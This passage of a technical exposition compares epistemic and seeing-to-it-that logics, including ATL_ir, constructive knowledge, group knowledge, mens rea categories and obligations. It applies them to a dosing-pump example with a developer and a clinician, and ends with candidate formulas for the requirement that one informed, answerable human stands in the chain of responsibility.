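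Requiring uniform strategies also breaks a familiar way of computing the answer. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ, which is why Naumov and Tao's backward method works for the missile procedure. In the dosing tree, that method would add ux because of mode A, uy because of mode B, and eventually r. It does not account for the two modes belonging to the same decision. With uniform strategies, the equivalence fails at r, where the right side is true and the left side is false.

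### Success from the actual state or from every possible one

The remaining fault is that the clauses test a strategy only on paths from the actual state. On this objective reading, "always pick mode A" succeeds at ux because the device happens to be of type x. On the subjective reading, a strategy must succeed from every state the agent considers possible.

The subjective reading underlies Schobbens's logic ATL_ir, in which i stands for imperfect information and r for imperfect recall. Jamroga and Ågotnes give its clause for the next step:

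- Objective: q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X φ if there is a uniform S_A such that λ[1] ⊨ φ for every λ in out(q, S_A).
- Subjective: q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ir X φ if there is a uniform S_A such that, for every agent a in A and every q′ with q ~a q′, λ[1] ⊨ φ for every λ in out(q′, S_A).

The clauses for G and U change in the same way. The formula ⟨⟨c⟩⟩_ir X safe is true at lx but false at ux, because the strategy must also work from uy. The formula ⟨⟨c⟩⟩_ir G safe is false at r, sx and sy, so the clinician no longer gains an ability by waiting for training to finish.

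For one person, this is the right formula for the clinician's case, but it does not distinguish between two kinds of failure. Suppose that a faulty pump gave an overdose in both modes. Then ⟨⟨c⟩⟩_ir X safe would be false for its user, who would have no safe mode to find. The formula is also false at ux, where the clinician has a safe mode but cannot identify it. The objective formula separates these cases. An investigator would probably want both readings, because better labelling might have helped only if there was a safe mode to find.

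ATL_ir also requires the people who carry out a strategy to be the ones who recognise it. In ATOL, a logic by Jamroga and van der Hoek, an operator specifies who acts, who identifies the strategy, and whether the second group must identify it separately, jointly or by common knowledge. ATOL can therefore express that the clinician has a safe strategy that the developer can identify. Jamroga and Ågotnes consider ATOL expressive enough for most purposes but cumbersome, because it needs a separate operator for every combination.

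### Constructive knowledge

Jamroga and Ågotnes get the same distinctions by changing what it means to know something, rather than changing the strategy operator. Their idea comes from constructive mathematics, in which you prove that an object exists by producing it. An agent constructively knows that a strategy exists if it can produce a single strategy that works in all the states it considers possible.

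To make this precise, they evaluate formulas at sets of states instead of single states. For a set Q, the main clauses are:

- Q ⊨ p if p is true at every state in Q.
- Q ⊨ ¬φ if Q ⊨ φ does not hold.
- Q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X φ if there is one uniform S_A such that {λ[1]} ⊨ φ for every path λ that starts at any state in Q while A follows S_A.
- Q ⊨ K_a φ if {q′} ⊨ φ for every state q′ that a cannot distinguish from some state in Q.
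- Q ⊨ 𝕂_a φ if Q′ ⊨ φ, where Q′ is the set of all states that a cannot distinguish from some state in Q.

K_a is ordinary knowledge and 𝕂_a is constructive knowledge. Both use the set of states that look alike to the agent. With K_a, the formula that follows is evaluated at each state separately, so a different strategy may succeed in each. With 𝕂_a, it is evaluated on the whole set at once, so the strategy operator requires a single strategy that succeeds in every state.

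At ux, 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is true if {ux, uy} ⊨ ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe, because the clinician cannot distinguish ux from uy. A uniform strategy prescribes the same mode at both states. Mode A harms the patient at uy and mode B harms the patient at ux, so the formula is false. At lx the set is {lx} and mode A keeps the patient safe, so the formula is true. Since ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe and K_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe keep their objective meanings, a single language now has a formula for each of Jamroga's three properties.

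The operators can also be nested. The formula 𝕂_d ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ X 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is true at sx. It means that the developer knows how to put the clinician in a position where he knows how to avoid an overdose, which she can do by labelling the device. With K_c in place of 𝕂_c, the formula would be far too easy to satisfy, because K_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is true in the next state whether or not she labels the device.

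Because formulas are evaluated at sets of states, an agent can "constructively know" something false. At ux the type is x, yet 𝕂_c ¬type_x is true there, because ¬type_x is evaluated at the set {ux, uy} and counts as true if type_x is not true at every state in that set. Jamroga and Ågotnes show that a restriction on the syntax prevents this, in effect by forbidding a negation directly after a constructive operator. The formula 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X ¬harm avoids this problem because the strategy operator stands between 𝕂_c and the negation, so the negation applies to one state at a time. For plain facts such as the controller's type, ordinary K_c is the right operator.

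### What the developer and the clinician know together

Logicians use three notions of group knowledge, each with its own relation between states. For a group A:

- Everyone knows φ, written E_A φ, if φ is true at every state that at least one member cannot distinguish from the actual one.
- φ is common knowledge, written C_A φ, if φ is true at every state reachable through any chain of such links. Everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
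- φ is distributed knowledge, written D_A φ, if φ is true at every state that no member can distinguish from the actual one. The members would know φ if they pooled their information.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's language has operators for mutual and common knowledge. Jamroga and Ågotnes add distributed knowledge and give each of the three a constructive counterpart, written 𝔼_A, ℂ_A and 𝔻_A, which requires a single strategy that works in all the states in question.

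At ux, the clinician cannot tell ux from uy, but the developer can. Their pooled information leaves only ux possible, so they have distributed knowledge that the type is x and that mode A is safe. The table gives the results for strategies that the clinician carries out.

| Formula | Who must identify the safe mode | At ux | At lx |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe | nobody | true | true |
| K_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe | nobody, but the clinician knows that there is one | true | true |
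| 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe | the clinician | false | true |
| 𝕂_d ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe | the developer | true | true |
| 𝔼_{d,c} ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe | each of them separately | false | true |
| ℂ_{d,c} ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe | both, as common knowledge | false | true |
| 𝔻_{d,c} ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe | both, after pooling what they know | true | true |

Neither of them can act on this knowledge alone, because the developer knows the safe mode but can only wait, and the clinician can pick a mode but doesn't know which one is safe. In this model, pooling their information adds nothing to what the developer already knows, but in other cases it can. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that wants to start production but cannot tell which of three phases the market is in. One expert can recognise only an oligopoly, and another can recognise only a bad market. In the third phase, which suits small firms, each expert can rule out one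 of the other two phases, so they can find the right plan together but not alone. A developer who knows a controller's training data and a test engineer who knows its failure cases could well need to pool their knowledge in the same way.

Distributed knowledge describes what would follow if people talked, whether or not they do. The clinician at ux knows whom to ask. K_c 𝕂_d ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is true there because the developer could name the safe mode at uy too. With 𝕂_c in place of K_c, the formula 𝕂_c 𝕂_d ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is false, because it requires the clinician to pick out a mode that the developer knows to be safe, which he cannot do. Asking can help him only if it is an action in the model. *Strengthening Agents Strategic Ability with Communication* instead adds communication operators to the logic itself.

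"Everyone knows" and "common knowledge" give the same results in the table only because the developer has no uncertainty. They give different results in a card game from Jamroga and Ågotnes. Two robots, a and b, each receive one of three cards (ace, king and queen, ranked from highest to lowest) and see only their own. Robot a may swap its card for the one left over. At the same time, b may change the ranking so that the queen beats the ace. Both want a to end up with the better card. Suppose a holds the ace and b the queen. The plan "a keeps its card and b leaves the ranking alone" wins. It would also win in the only other deal a considers possible, where b holds the king, and in the only other deal b considers possible, where a holds the king. Each robot can therefore identify the plan as a winning one on its own.

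However, it is not common knowledge. Robot a considers it possible that b holds the king, and if b does, b considers it possible that a holds the queen. Continuing this chain of possibilities eventually reaches all six deals. No uniform plan wins in all of them, because when a has the queen, it must swap if b has the king and keep its card if b has the ace.

Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, study two agents much like the clinician and the developer. One can act but has no information about the state of the game, while the other knows the state perfectly but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. They prove that the current state can never become common knowledge between them. The dosing model avoids this result because the developer has one earlier move. The type is common knowledge at lx, where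 she has labeled the device, but not at ux, where she has stayed silent.

Her move also affects what the two can do as a team. The formula ℂ_{d,c} ⟨⟨d,c⟩⟩ G safe is true at r and sx because the developer can label every device, the clinician can follow the label, and this joint plan works from every state they need to consider. It is false at ux. Expressing whether anyone is to blame for the lost opportunity requires a formula about the past.

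### Knowing which strategy someone follows

Even common knowledge of a successful joint plan does not ensure that two people follow the same plan. Three kinds of plan avoid an overdose from r:

| Developer | Clinician |
|---|---|
| labels every device | follows the label |
| labels only type x | follows the label, and picks mode B if there is none |
| labels only type y | follows the label, and picks mode A if there is none |

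Suppose the developer labels only type x, and the clinician assumes that she labels only type y. When a device of type y arrives without a label, he picks mode A and the patient gets an overdose. Each of them has carried out their part of a plan that works, but the two plans are different. The clinician does not know the developer's strategy, and no formula in ATEL or the repairs discussed so far can express this, because strategies are not part of the states that agents know about.

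*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) includes each agent's strategy in the global state. Agents choose their strategies at the start of a run and keep them throughout. The name σ(i) refers to agent i's strategy and can be used in a knowledge operator wherever an agent's name can. For a clinician c and a developer d, D_{c,σ(d)} φ is then true if φ follows from what the clinician observes together with the developer's strategy.

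Their example comes from computer security. A program encrypts a secret bit with a key bit. If the key is 0, it sends the secret unchanged, and if the key is 1, it sends the opposite. The program may also use the key's complement instead. An eavesdropper who sees only the transmitted bit learns nothing about the secret. Suppose a virus makes the program use the key when it is 0 and its complement when it is 1. The program then always sends the secret unchanged. An eavesdropper who knows this strategy can read every secret, but one who doesn't still cannot rule out proper encryption.

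For the dosing controller, suppose that the developer in fact labels only type y. At ux the clinician sees no label. K_c type_x is false, because he considers other strategies of hers possible, including one on which she never labels anything. D_{c,σ(d)} type_x is true, because a device of type y would have had a label under her actual strategy. This handles the developer's promise without deleting uy from the model. Uy remains possible under other strategies, and the clinician benefits from the promise only if he knows that she keeps it. To state that he does, Huang and van der Meyden introduce a variable x for a global state and a formula e_σ(d)(x), which is true when the developer's present strategy is the same as in x. The clinician knows her strategy if

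∃x (e_σ(d)(x) ∧ K_c e_σ(d)(x)).

An agent's own strategy must also be added to the agent's information explicitly. Suppose the clinician's strategy at lx is to follow the label. K_c X safe is still false, because his local state contains only what he observes, and he would observe the same thing if his strategy were to pick mode B. D_{c,σ(c)} X safe adds his strategy to that information and is true. At ux, this second formula is false whichever of the two modes his strategy picks, since each would harm the patient on one of the two types.

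Knowing how can then be written as ∃x K_c (e_σ(c)(x) → X safe), which means that there is a strategy such that, in every situation the clinician considers possible, using it makes the next state safe. If the model includes all of his uniform strategies, this formula is true at lx and false at ux, like 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe. It is longer, but it uses only ordinary knowledge and a quantifier, so negation doesn't cause the problems it causes with constructive operators. 𝕂_c is easier to read and is enough if the modeller cares only about whether the clinician could have identified the safe mode. To represent what the clinician assumed about the developer's labelling, the modeller has to put the strategies into the state.

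## Expressing what someone knowingly did in seeing-to-it-that logic

Suppose the clinician has an unlabelled device of type x in front of him. The formulas of alternating-time logic have the same truth values at ux whether he picks mode A or mode B, because they describe what people could ensure rather than what they do. After an overdose, an investigator also wants to know what the clinician did and whether he knew he was doing it. Seeing-to-it-that logic, or stit logic, has formulas for both. It goes back to articles by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu.

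### What a choice guarantees

Stit logic evaluates formulas at moments paired with histories. Each history in the dosing tree can be named after the outcome it ends in, so the pair ux/uxB is the moment ux on the history where the clinician picks mode B and the patient gets an overdose.

An agent's choice divides the histories into groups called choice cells. By acting, the agent settles which cell contains the actual history, but not which history within the cell it is. The developer's cells at sx are {lxA, lxB} for labelling the device and {uxA, uxB} for staying silent. The clinician's cells at ux are {uxA} and {uxB}.

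The cells must meet two conditions. Nobody can choose between histories that stay together for at least one more moment, so the developer at sx cannot pick uxA over uxB. Agents' choices must also be independent, which means any combination of cells, one for each agent, has a history in common. Otherwise one agent's choice could make another's simultaneous choice impossible.

Apart from X, which again refers to the next moment on the history, the main operators have these truth conditions:

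- □φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m. In other words, φ is inevitable at m.
- ◇φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for at least one history h′ through m.
- [i] φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every h′ in the cell that i chooses on h.

The operator [i] is the Chellas operator, named after the logician Brian Chellas. At ux/uxB, [c] X harm is true because the clinician's cell contains only uxB. At sx/uxB, [d] XX harm is false because the developer's silence is also compatible with uxA, so she does not see to it that the patient gets an overdose.

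The Chellas operator also credits people with things they had no part in. At ux, [c] type_x is true whatever the clinician does, because the type is already fixed. If a faulty pump gave an overdose in both modes, its user would see to the harm by picking either. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of ‘Seeing-to-it-that’*, define the usual remedy, the deliberative operator:

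[i dstit] φ = [i] φ ∧ ¬□φ.

The dstit operator also requires that φ was not already inevitable. At ux/uxB, [c dstit] X harm is true, but the corresponding formula is false for the user of the faulty pump.

The extra condition is fairly weak. Suppose the clinician's only alternative to mode B is to hand the pump to a colleague, who might pick either mode. If the clinician picks mode B, he deliberately sees to the harm, since it was not inevitable, even though he had no choice that guaranteed the patient's safety.

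### Knowing what one's choice guarantees

K_i has the same definition as before, with moment-history pairs in place of states. The clinician cannot distinguish ux/uxA from uy/uyA, or ux/uxB from uy/uyB, but at lx and ly he can tell every pair apart.

The formula K_i [i] φ means that i knowingly sees to it that φ. Jan Broersen introduced this notion of "knowingly doing" into stit logic. At ux/uxB the clinician sees to it that harm follows, but K_c [c] X harm is false because he cannot distinguish this pair from uy/uyB, where the same choice gives the correct dose. At lx/lxB he has read the label and can distinguish this pair from every other, so K_c [c] X harm is true and he overdoses the patient knowingly.

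Putting ◇ in front turns a formula about action into one about ability. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* contrasts causal ability, ◇[i] φ, with Broersen's epistemic ability, ◇K_i [i] φ. A third formula, K_i ◇[i] φ, looks much like the second but is weaker:

- K_c ◇[c] X safe is true at ux. In each situation the clinician considers possible, some choice of his keeps the patient safe.
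- ◇K_c [c] X safe is false at ux. It requires one choice that he would know to be safe while making it, and he has no such choice.

These formulas match K_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe and 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe in alternating-time logic. Stit logic can distinguish the two without a special knowledge operator because K_c applies to a pair in which the choice is already fixed.

### Why actions need labels

Each choice cell exists at only one moment. The cells {uxB} and {uyB} share no history, and the tree does not record that the clinician presses the same button in both. John Horty and Eric Pacuit therefore distinguish action tokens, which are the cells, from action types such as "pick mode B", which can recur at different moments. They argue that to know which action guarantees a result, an agent must know the action type.

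Horty and Pacuit need types because their links join whole moments, which leaves agents ignorant of their own choices. K_c [c] X harm would then be false at lx/lxB, even though the clinician has read the label and chosen the wrong mode. Their operator [i kstit] avoids this by keeping the type fixed. [i kstit] φ is true at m/h if the type that i executes there would guarantee φ at every moment i cannot distinguish from m. As expected, the clinician who chooses mode B knowingly harms the patient at lx, which the clinician can distinguish from every other moment, but not at ux, which the clinician cannot distinguish from uy, where mode B does not harm the patient.

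*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* objects that with types, agents always know which action they are taking. In the bomb-squad story, Ethan might secure one of the two detonators without knowing which, because he can't tell them apart. Horty and Pacuit also require that moments which look alike offer the same types, and no finite set of axioms in their logic can express this. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* therefore replaces types with links between pairs. It requires that if two pairs look alike, every history through one of the moments has a counterpart through the other that also looks alike. The logic can express this condition, which makes ◇K_i φ → K_i ◇φ valid, so whoever can knowingly do something also knows that they can do it.

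Still, a modeller needs labels to draw the links. Suppose someone links ux/uxA to uy/uyB, and ux/uxB to uy/uyA, because the two choices in each pair have the same effect. K_c [c] X safe is then true at ux/uxA, so the clinician counts as knowingly keeping the patient safe without any information about the type. These links meet the condition just described, and no formal test would reject them. They are wrong because they match choices by their results instead of by what the clinician perceives himself doing, which here is pressing a button marked A or B.

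### Before, during and after the choice

What someone knows changes as choices become public. *Stit Semantics* has a formula for knowledge at each stage and another for know-how. In these formulas, Y means "at the previous moment" and [Ags] marks what everyone's choices together guarantee. The table applies the formulas to the clinician when he picks mode B.

| Kind of knowledge | Formula | At ux/uxB | At lx/lxB |
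|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice (*ex ante*) that harm follows | □K_c □X harm | false | false |
| During the choice (*ex interim*) that harm follows | K_c [c] X harm | false | true |
| After the choice (*ex post*) that harm followed | X K_c Y [Ags] X harm | true | true |
| Know-how to avoid harm | □K_c ◇K_c [c] X safe | false | true |

Before the choice, an agent can know only what will happen whatever anybody does. At lx the clinician does not know before the choice that there will be an overdose, because he can still prevent one. He would know this beforehand if he knew that the pump was faulty in both modes. Whoever knows something before the choice also knows it during the choice, and whoever knows it during the choice knows it afterwards.

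The reverse does not hold, and the clinician at ux/uxB shows why it should not. Once he sees the patient's reaction, he knows that he has caused an overdose, but he did not know it when he pressed the button. An earlier logic by Emiliano Lorini and colleagues excludes this case because it requires anyone who knows afterwards that they brought something about to have known it while choosing. It therefore cannot represent the excuse that someone found out too late.

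Knowledge can also remain incomplete after the event. When Luther deliberately sets off his bomb, the explosion destroys the evidence of which bomb went off. Benji learns that there was an explosion, but not that Luther caused it. *Stit Semantics* expresses this lack of knowledge with a formula that is true in that model. For a medical device, what people can learn afterwards depends on what the logs preserve, and the modeller must represent this dependence with links between the outcomes.

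The know-how formula means that, whatever the clinician chooses, he knows that he could knowingly keep the patient safe. Because the dosing tree gives moments that look alike matching histories, the formula reduces to ◇K_c [c] X safe. This shorter version can describe what the developer does by staying silent. Let "stuck" abbreviate ¬◇K_c [c] X safe, so that it is true when the clinician does not know how to avoid an overdose. Then the following formula is true at both sx/uxA and sx/uxB:

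K_d [d] X stuck.

The developer cannot tell these two pairs apart because she does not know which mode the clinician will pick. But both lead to ux, where he does not know how to avoid harm. By staying silent, she therefore knowingly sees to it that he lacks this knowledge, though she does not see to it that harm occurs.

Whether K_d [d] X stuck is true depends partly on what she knows about the clinician. Suppose some hospitals have a service manual listing each device's type, and she does not know which hospital will get this device. If it goes to a hospital without the manual, her silence still leaves the clinician stuck, so [d] X stuck is true. But K_d [d] X stuck is false, because for all she knows he can look up the type. If a modeller leaves the manual out of the tree, she will appear to have knowingly left him without information.

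### Modes of *mens rea* and categories of responsibility

Criminal law has long graded acts by the state of mind behind them, known as *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). The American Model Penal Code, for example, distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Broersen developed his logic to represent such differences. He derived three categories of responsibility from the modes of *mens rea*: causal, for bringing something about; informational, for doing so knowingly; and motivational, for doing so knowingly and intentionally.

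*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* expresses each category in formulas, with an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions. The formula I_i φ means that agent i intends φ.

| Category | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [i] φ ∧ ◇[i] ¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[i] ¬φ |
| Informational | K_i [i] φ ∧ ◇K_i [i] ¬φ | φ ∧ K_i ¬[i] ¬φ ∧ ◇K_i [i] ¬φ |
| Motivational | K_i [i] φ ∧ I_i [i] φ ∧ ◇K_i [i] ¬φ | φ ∧ K_i ¬[i] ¬φ ∧ I_i ¬[i] ¬φ ∧ ◇K_i [i] ¬φ |

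Every entry ends with an alternative the agent had, following the philosophical principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. The alternative must be a choice that guarantees ¬φ, which is a stronger condition than the deliberative operator requires. The published language has no temporal operators, so X must be added to the language before these formulas can be applied to the dosing tree.

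When φ is "X harm", the clinician at ux/uxB is only causally responsible. He caused the overdose and could have prevented it, but he did not know which choice would have done so. At lx/lxB he is informationally responsible, and also motivationally responsible if he meant to cause the overdose.

None of the six formulas makes the developer responsible for the overdose, because even a labelled device can end up in mode B, so no choice of hers at sx guarantees that the patient is safe. *A Logic-Based Analysis* concedes that its demand for alternatives leads to "leniency on blameworthy agents". She is, however, informationally responsible for "X stuck" in the active form, since her silence guarantees it and she could knowingly have prevented it by labelling the device. To hold her answerable for the patient's injury, an investigator would have to add a step linking her responsibility for the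 clinician's ignorance to that injury.

Her responsibility is active here even though she stayed silent, because the logic treats silence as a choice like any other. It would become passive if a sales representative could add a label at the same time, since her silence would then no longer guarantee that the label was missing. If the representative also did nothing, the clinician would be stuck, and she could have prevented that by speaking.

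### Intention

In this logic, a person's intentions form a collection of sets of moment-history pairs that she considers possible before acting. Any two non-empty sets in the collection must overlap, so that her intentions are consistent. In a finite model, the collection has one smallest non-empty set, which contains the pairs in which all her intentions are fulfilled. The formula I_i φ is true if φ is true at every pair in that set.

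Suppose the developer stays silent only to avoid an afternoon of paperwork. She intends to leave the device unlabelled, so her smallest set contains only pairs in which she stays silent. The clinician will be stuck in all of those pairs, so I_d [d] X stuck is also true. She therefore counts as motivationally responsible, just like a developer who wants to keep the clinician uninformed.

This follows from the axioms, so it is not specific to the example. People intend whatever they know beforehand will be true on every choice, and their intentions are closed under logical consequence. So anyone who intends one thing and knows beforehand that it brings another with it also intends the other. The operator therefore cannot separate purpose from a certain side effect, a distinction the Model Penal Code draws. A modeller who needs that distinction would do better to stop at the informational category.

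### Obligation

An agent's obligations depend on a number assigned to each history, which measures how good that history is. She objectively ought to bring about φ if all her best actions, given how things really are, guarantee it. She subjectively ought to bring about φ if all her best actions guarantee it in every situation she considers possible. In the subjective case, one action is better than another only if it does at least as well in all of those situations.

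Horty's puzzles about a hidden coin show why objective and subjective oughts can differ. A gambler, here called Alice, may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. In one version, a correct bet and refraining both pay ten euros, and a wrong bet pays nothing. Alice plainly ought to refrain, since that wins ten euros without risk. But the objective ought does not require it, because betting correctly is just as good. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* shows that the subjective ought does require it, because only refraining is at least as good as the alternatives whichever side of the coin is up.

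In another version, refraining pays nothing. Alice then knows that she objectively ought to win but has no action that she knows will win. The clinician at ux is in much the same position. If safe histories have the value 1 and harmful ones 0, he objectively ought to keep the patient safe, because mode A does so. He has no subjective ought to keep the patient safe at ux, because each mode is better on one of the two types, but at lx he has both the objective and the subjective ought.

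*A Logic-Based Analysis* uses these combinations to set four levels of blame or praise. The highest level applies when both oughts hold, the second when only the subjective ought holds, the third when only the objective ought holds, and the lowest when neither holds. Within each level, the category of responsibility sets the degree. An overdose at lx/lxB therefore falls on the highest level. An overdose at ux/uxB falls on the third, with the lowest degree of blame at that level because the clinician's responsibility is only causal.

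The same method fails to produce the developer's obvious duty to label the device. With the values 1 and 0, she has no objective ought to do so, because labelling can lead to an overdose and not labelling can lead to a correct dose. For labelling to be her only best action, every history with a label must be at least as good as every history without one. An overdose on a labelled device would then have to be at least as good as a correct dose on an unlabelled one, which nobody would accept.

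*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) solves this with probabilities. It adds a belief-dependent ought, under which an agent ought to do what maximises expected value by her own probabilities. If the developer thinks that clinicians pick the right mode for 95% of labelled devices but only half of unlabelled ones, the expected value is 0.95 for labelling and 0.5 for not labelling, so she ought to label.

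In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's example, a hospital patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic will kill him if he has eaten in the past eight hours. He had a full meal an hour before he arrived, but the nurses' chart gives the wrong time. The anaesthetist trusts the chart and gives him the anaesthetic, and he dies. She caused his death, but she acted on a justified but false belief, and they argue that she should not be held culpable.

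The dosing clinician can go wrong in the same way. In the tree so far, he is uncertain at ux. Suppose instead that he is convinced that the device is of type y, meaning that he gives this probability 1. He then picks mode B and overdoses the patient, even though he does exactly what he ought to do given his beliefs. The probabilities alone do not show whether he had good grounds for his conviction.

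### Game structures and propositional control

Stit trees contain infinite histories, and engineers rarely use such trees to describe their systems. Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, interpret a stit language on game structures instead. They replace each history with a trace, an infinite sequence of states and joint actions. Two traces are equivalent for an agent if they start in the same state and the agent takes the same action there. The formula [i] φ is true on a trace if φ is true on all traces equivalent to it for agent i. In the dosing structure, [c] X harm is true on a trace that starts at ux with the clinician picking mode B, because every such trace leads to uxB.

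They prove that a formula is satisfiable in trees with discrete time exactly when it is satisfiable in game structures where a joint action may have several possible results. These structures can represent training without an environment player, with either sx or sy following when everybody waits at r. A modeller can also keep the environment player and evaluate both strategy formulas and stit formulas in the existing dosing structure.

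The translation also shows that a bare tree lacks action labels. To build a game structure from a tree, Boudou and Lorini use the choice cells as the names of the actions. The cells {uxB} and {uyB} therefore become two different actions, although the clinician presses the same button in both. In a game structure written directly for the pump, both would have the label "mode B", and this shared label is needed to express what the clinician knowingly did.

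Their language has no knowledge operator, though they plan to add one. For the pump, a simple way to add it, which is not from their paper, would be to treat two traces as indistinguishable for the clinician when he cannot tell their first states apart and his first action has the same name in both. K_c [c] X harm then has the same values as in the tree, and only the links between states have to be drawn by hand.

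Herzig and colleagues use propositional variables to record which facts are true in a state, which agents control them and which agents are attempting to change them. A fact changes at the next step if an agent who controls it attempts to change it, and otherwise stays the same. Agents can control who controls a fact and who attempts to change it. For example, if an agent turns on the heating and at the same time orders another agent to close the window, the heating is on after one step and the window is closed after two. An agent can also give up control, as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the mast and so deliberately sees to it that he stays away from the sirens.

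For an unlabelled pump of type x, a state could record the type, that the clinician controls whether mode B is on, and that he is attempting to switch it on. The overdose is then type x combined with mode B. Since the whole future follows from a finite list of such facts, a program can check stit formulas without searching an infinite tree. The language also suffices to define one agent's influence over another, but like Boudou and Lorini's, it has no operator for knowledge.

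The finite description comes with the strong assumption that facts never change by themselves, and that whenever a fact becomes true, some individual agent has seen to it. Some agent must therefore have seen to the type that results from training, unless the modeller starts after training and checks each type separately. The assumption is harmless for an ordinary switch, but for a trained controller it rules out, before anyone runs a check, the possibility that a dangerous property arose without any agent bringing it about.

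## Encoding the requirement that one knowledgeable human stands in the chain

Four of the eight outcomes in the dosing model are harmful. The clinician had read the label at lxB and lyA but still picked the wrong mode, and he had no label to read at uxB and uyA. In all four, the developer knew the controller's type but did not see herself as answerable, while the clinician knew that he was answerable. A formula for the tracing condition should therefore be true at lxB and lyA, where the clinician meets both clauses, and false at uxB and uyA, where each person meets only one.

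The tracing formulas below combine published operators for knowledge, time and choice in new ways, and the dosing model is their only test so far.

### Four candidate formulas

In this model the type and the mode together determine the outcome, so a person who knows the type understands what the controller can do. For a human h, let

informed_h = K_h type_x ∨ K_h type_y.

The disjunction has to stand outside the knowledge operator. K_h (type_x ∨ type_y) is true of anybody who knows that training has finished, since every controller is one type or the other. The proposition aware_h again means that h understands that others may rightly hold h answerable. The candidates are:

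- **Possible:** K_d EF harm ∨ K_c EF harm. Somebody knows that an overdose can happen.
- **Knowing:** K_d [d] X harm ∨ K_c [c] X harm. Somebody knows that the choice they are making will cause one.
- **Split:** (informed_d ∨ informed_c) ∧ (aware_d ∨ aware_c). Somebody knows the type, and somebody knows that they are answerable.
- **Single:** (informed_d ∧ aware_d) ∨ (informed_c ∧ aware_c). One and the same person knows both.

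The table gives their values at the moment when the clinician picks the mode that leads to each outcome.

| Formula | lxB | lyA | uxB | uyA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | true | true | true | true |
| Knowing | true | true | false | false |
| Split | true | true | true | true |
| Single | true | true | false | false |

The condition Possible is far too weak. It is already true at r, before the controller has a type, because both people know from the start that some combination of type and mode will harm a patient. A general warning in the pump's manual would satisfy it.

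Knowing and Single have the same values here but express different things. When the clinician reads the label and picks the right mode, Knowing is false because no harm follows, while Single is still true. The tracing condition applies to that case too, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend it as more than a way to find someone to blame after an accident. The two formulas can also differ when harm occurs. Suppose the clinician believes that only the hospital answers for overdoses, so aware_c is false. If he picks mode B at lx, Knowing is true because he knows what he is doing, but Single is false because nobody meets both clauses.

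### The scope of "some human"

Write ∃h for "for some human h in the chain". Split and Single then contain the same two ingredients:

- Split: ∃h informed_h ∧ ∃h aware_h
- Single: ∃h (informed_h ∧ aware_h)

In Split, each "some human" covers only one clause, so different people may satisfy them. Multiplying out the formula for two people shows exactly what it lets through:

(informed_d ∧ aware_d) ∨ (informed_c ∧ aware_c) ∨ (informed_d ∧ aware_c) ∨ (informed_c ∧ aware_d).

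The first two terms make up Single. Both are false at ux, and Split is true there only because of the term informed_d ∧ aware_c, which means that the developer is informed and the clinician is answerable. The programmers and commanders in the 2018 weapon example satisfy the same term.

For a chain of n people, Split has n² terms, and Single keeps only the n terms in which both conditions apply to the same person. With ten people, there are 90 ways to satisfy Split by combining one person's understanding with another's sense of responsibility. A company can easily check Split when it means to check Single. If its release form has one box for "somebody on the team understands the model's limits" and another for "somebody has accepted responsibility", two people can tick them without either being in a position to answer for the system.

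Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a requirement with a different quantifier. Whenever a human makes a decision with moral implications for the system, that human should be aware of their responsibility for it, even if an AI system carries the decision out. They call this the forward link. Its awareness part can be written as

∀h (decides_h → aware_h),

where decides_d is true at sx and sy, and decides_c is true wherever the clinician picks a mode. On every run through the dosing model, this fails when the developer decides about the label. It therefore rejects all four harmful outcomes, including the two that Single accepts. But it can also hold when Single fails, for example if everybody accepts responsibility for a controller that nobody understands. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their links may demand more than the original tracing condition. A modeller who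 wants only that condition needs "some human", with both clauses inside its scope.

### "At an earlier point"

The results above depend on evaluating Single before the treatment. At the outcomes, Single is true in all four cases, because the clinician sees the patient's reaction and works out the type. If the formula counted this hindsight, every responsibility gap would close once someone was harmed.

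One way to look back from the outcome is to use a past operator. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, include several in their logic, among them "Once". Once φ is true if φ is true now or was true at some earlier step. Because this includes the present, Once Single is still true at uxB. The operator Y, "at the previous step", gives the right answer when the outcome first occurs, but the outcome state then repeats for ever, so one step later Y refers to the outcome itself. A more robust formula uses a proposition "open" that is true at the seven states before the treatment ends:

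G (harm → Once (open ∧ Single)).

This is false on the runs to uxB and uyA and true on all the others.

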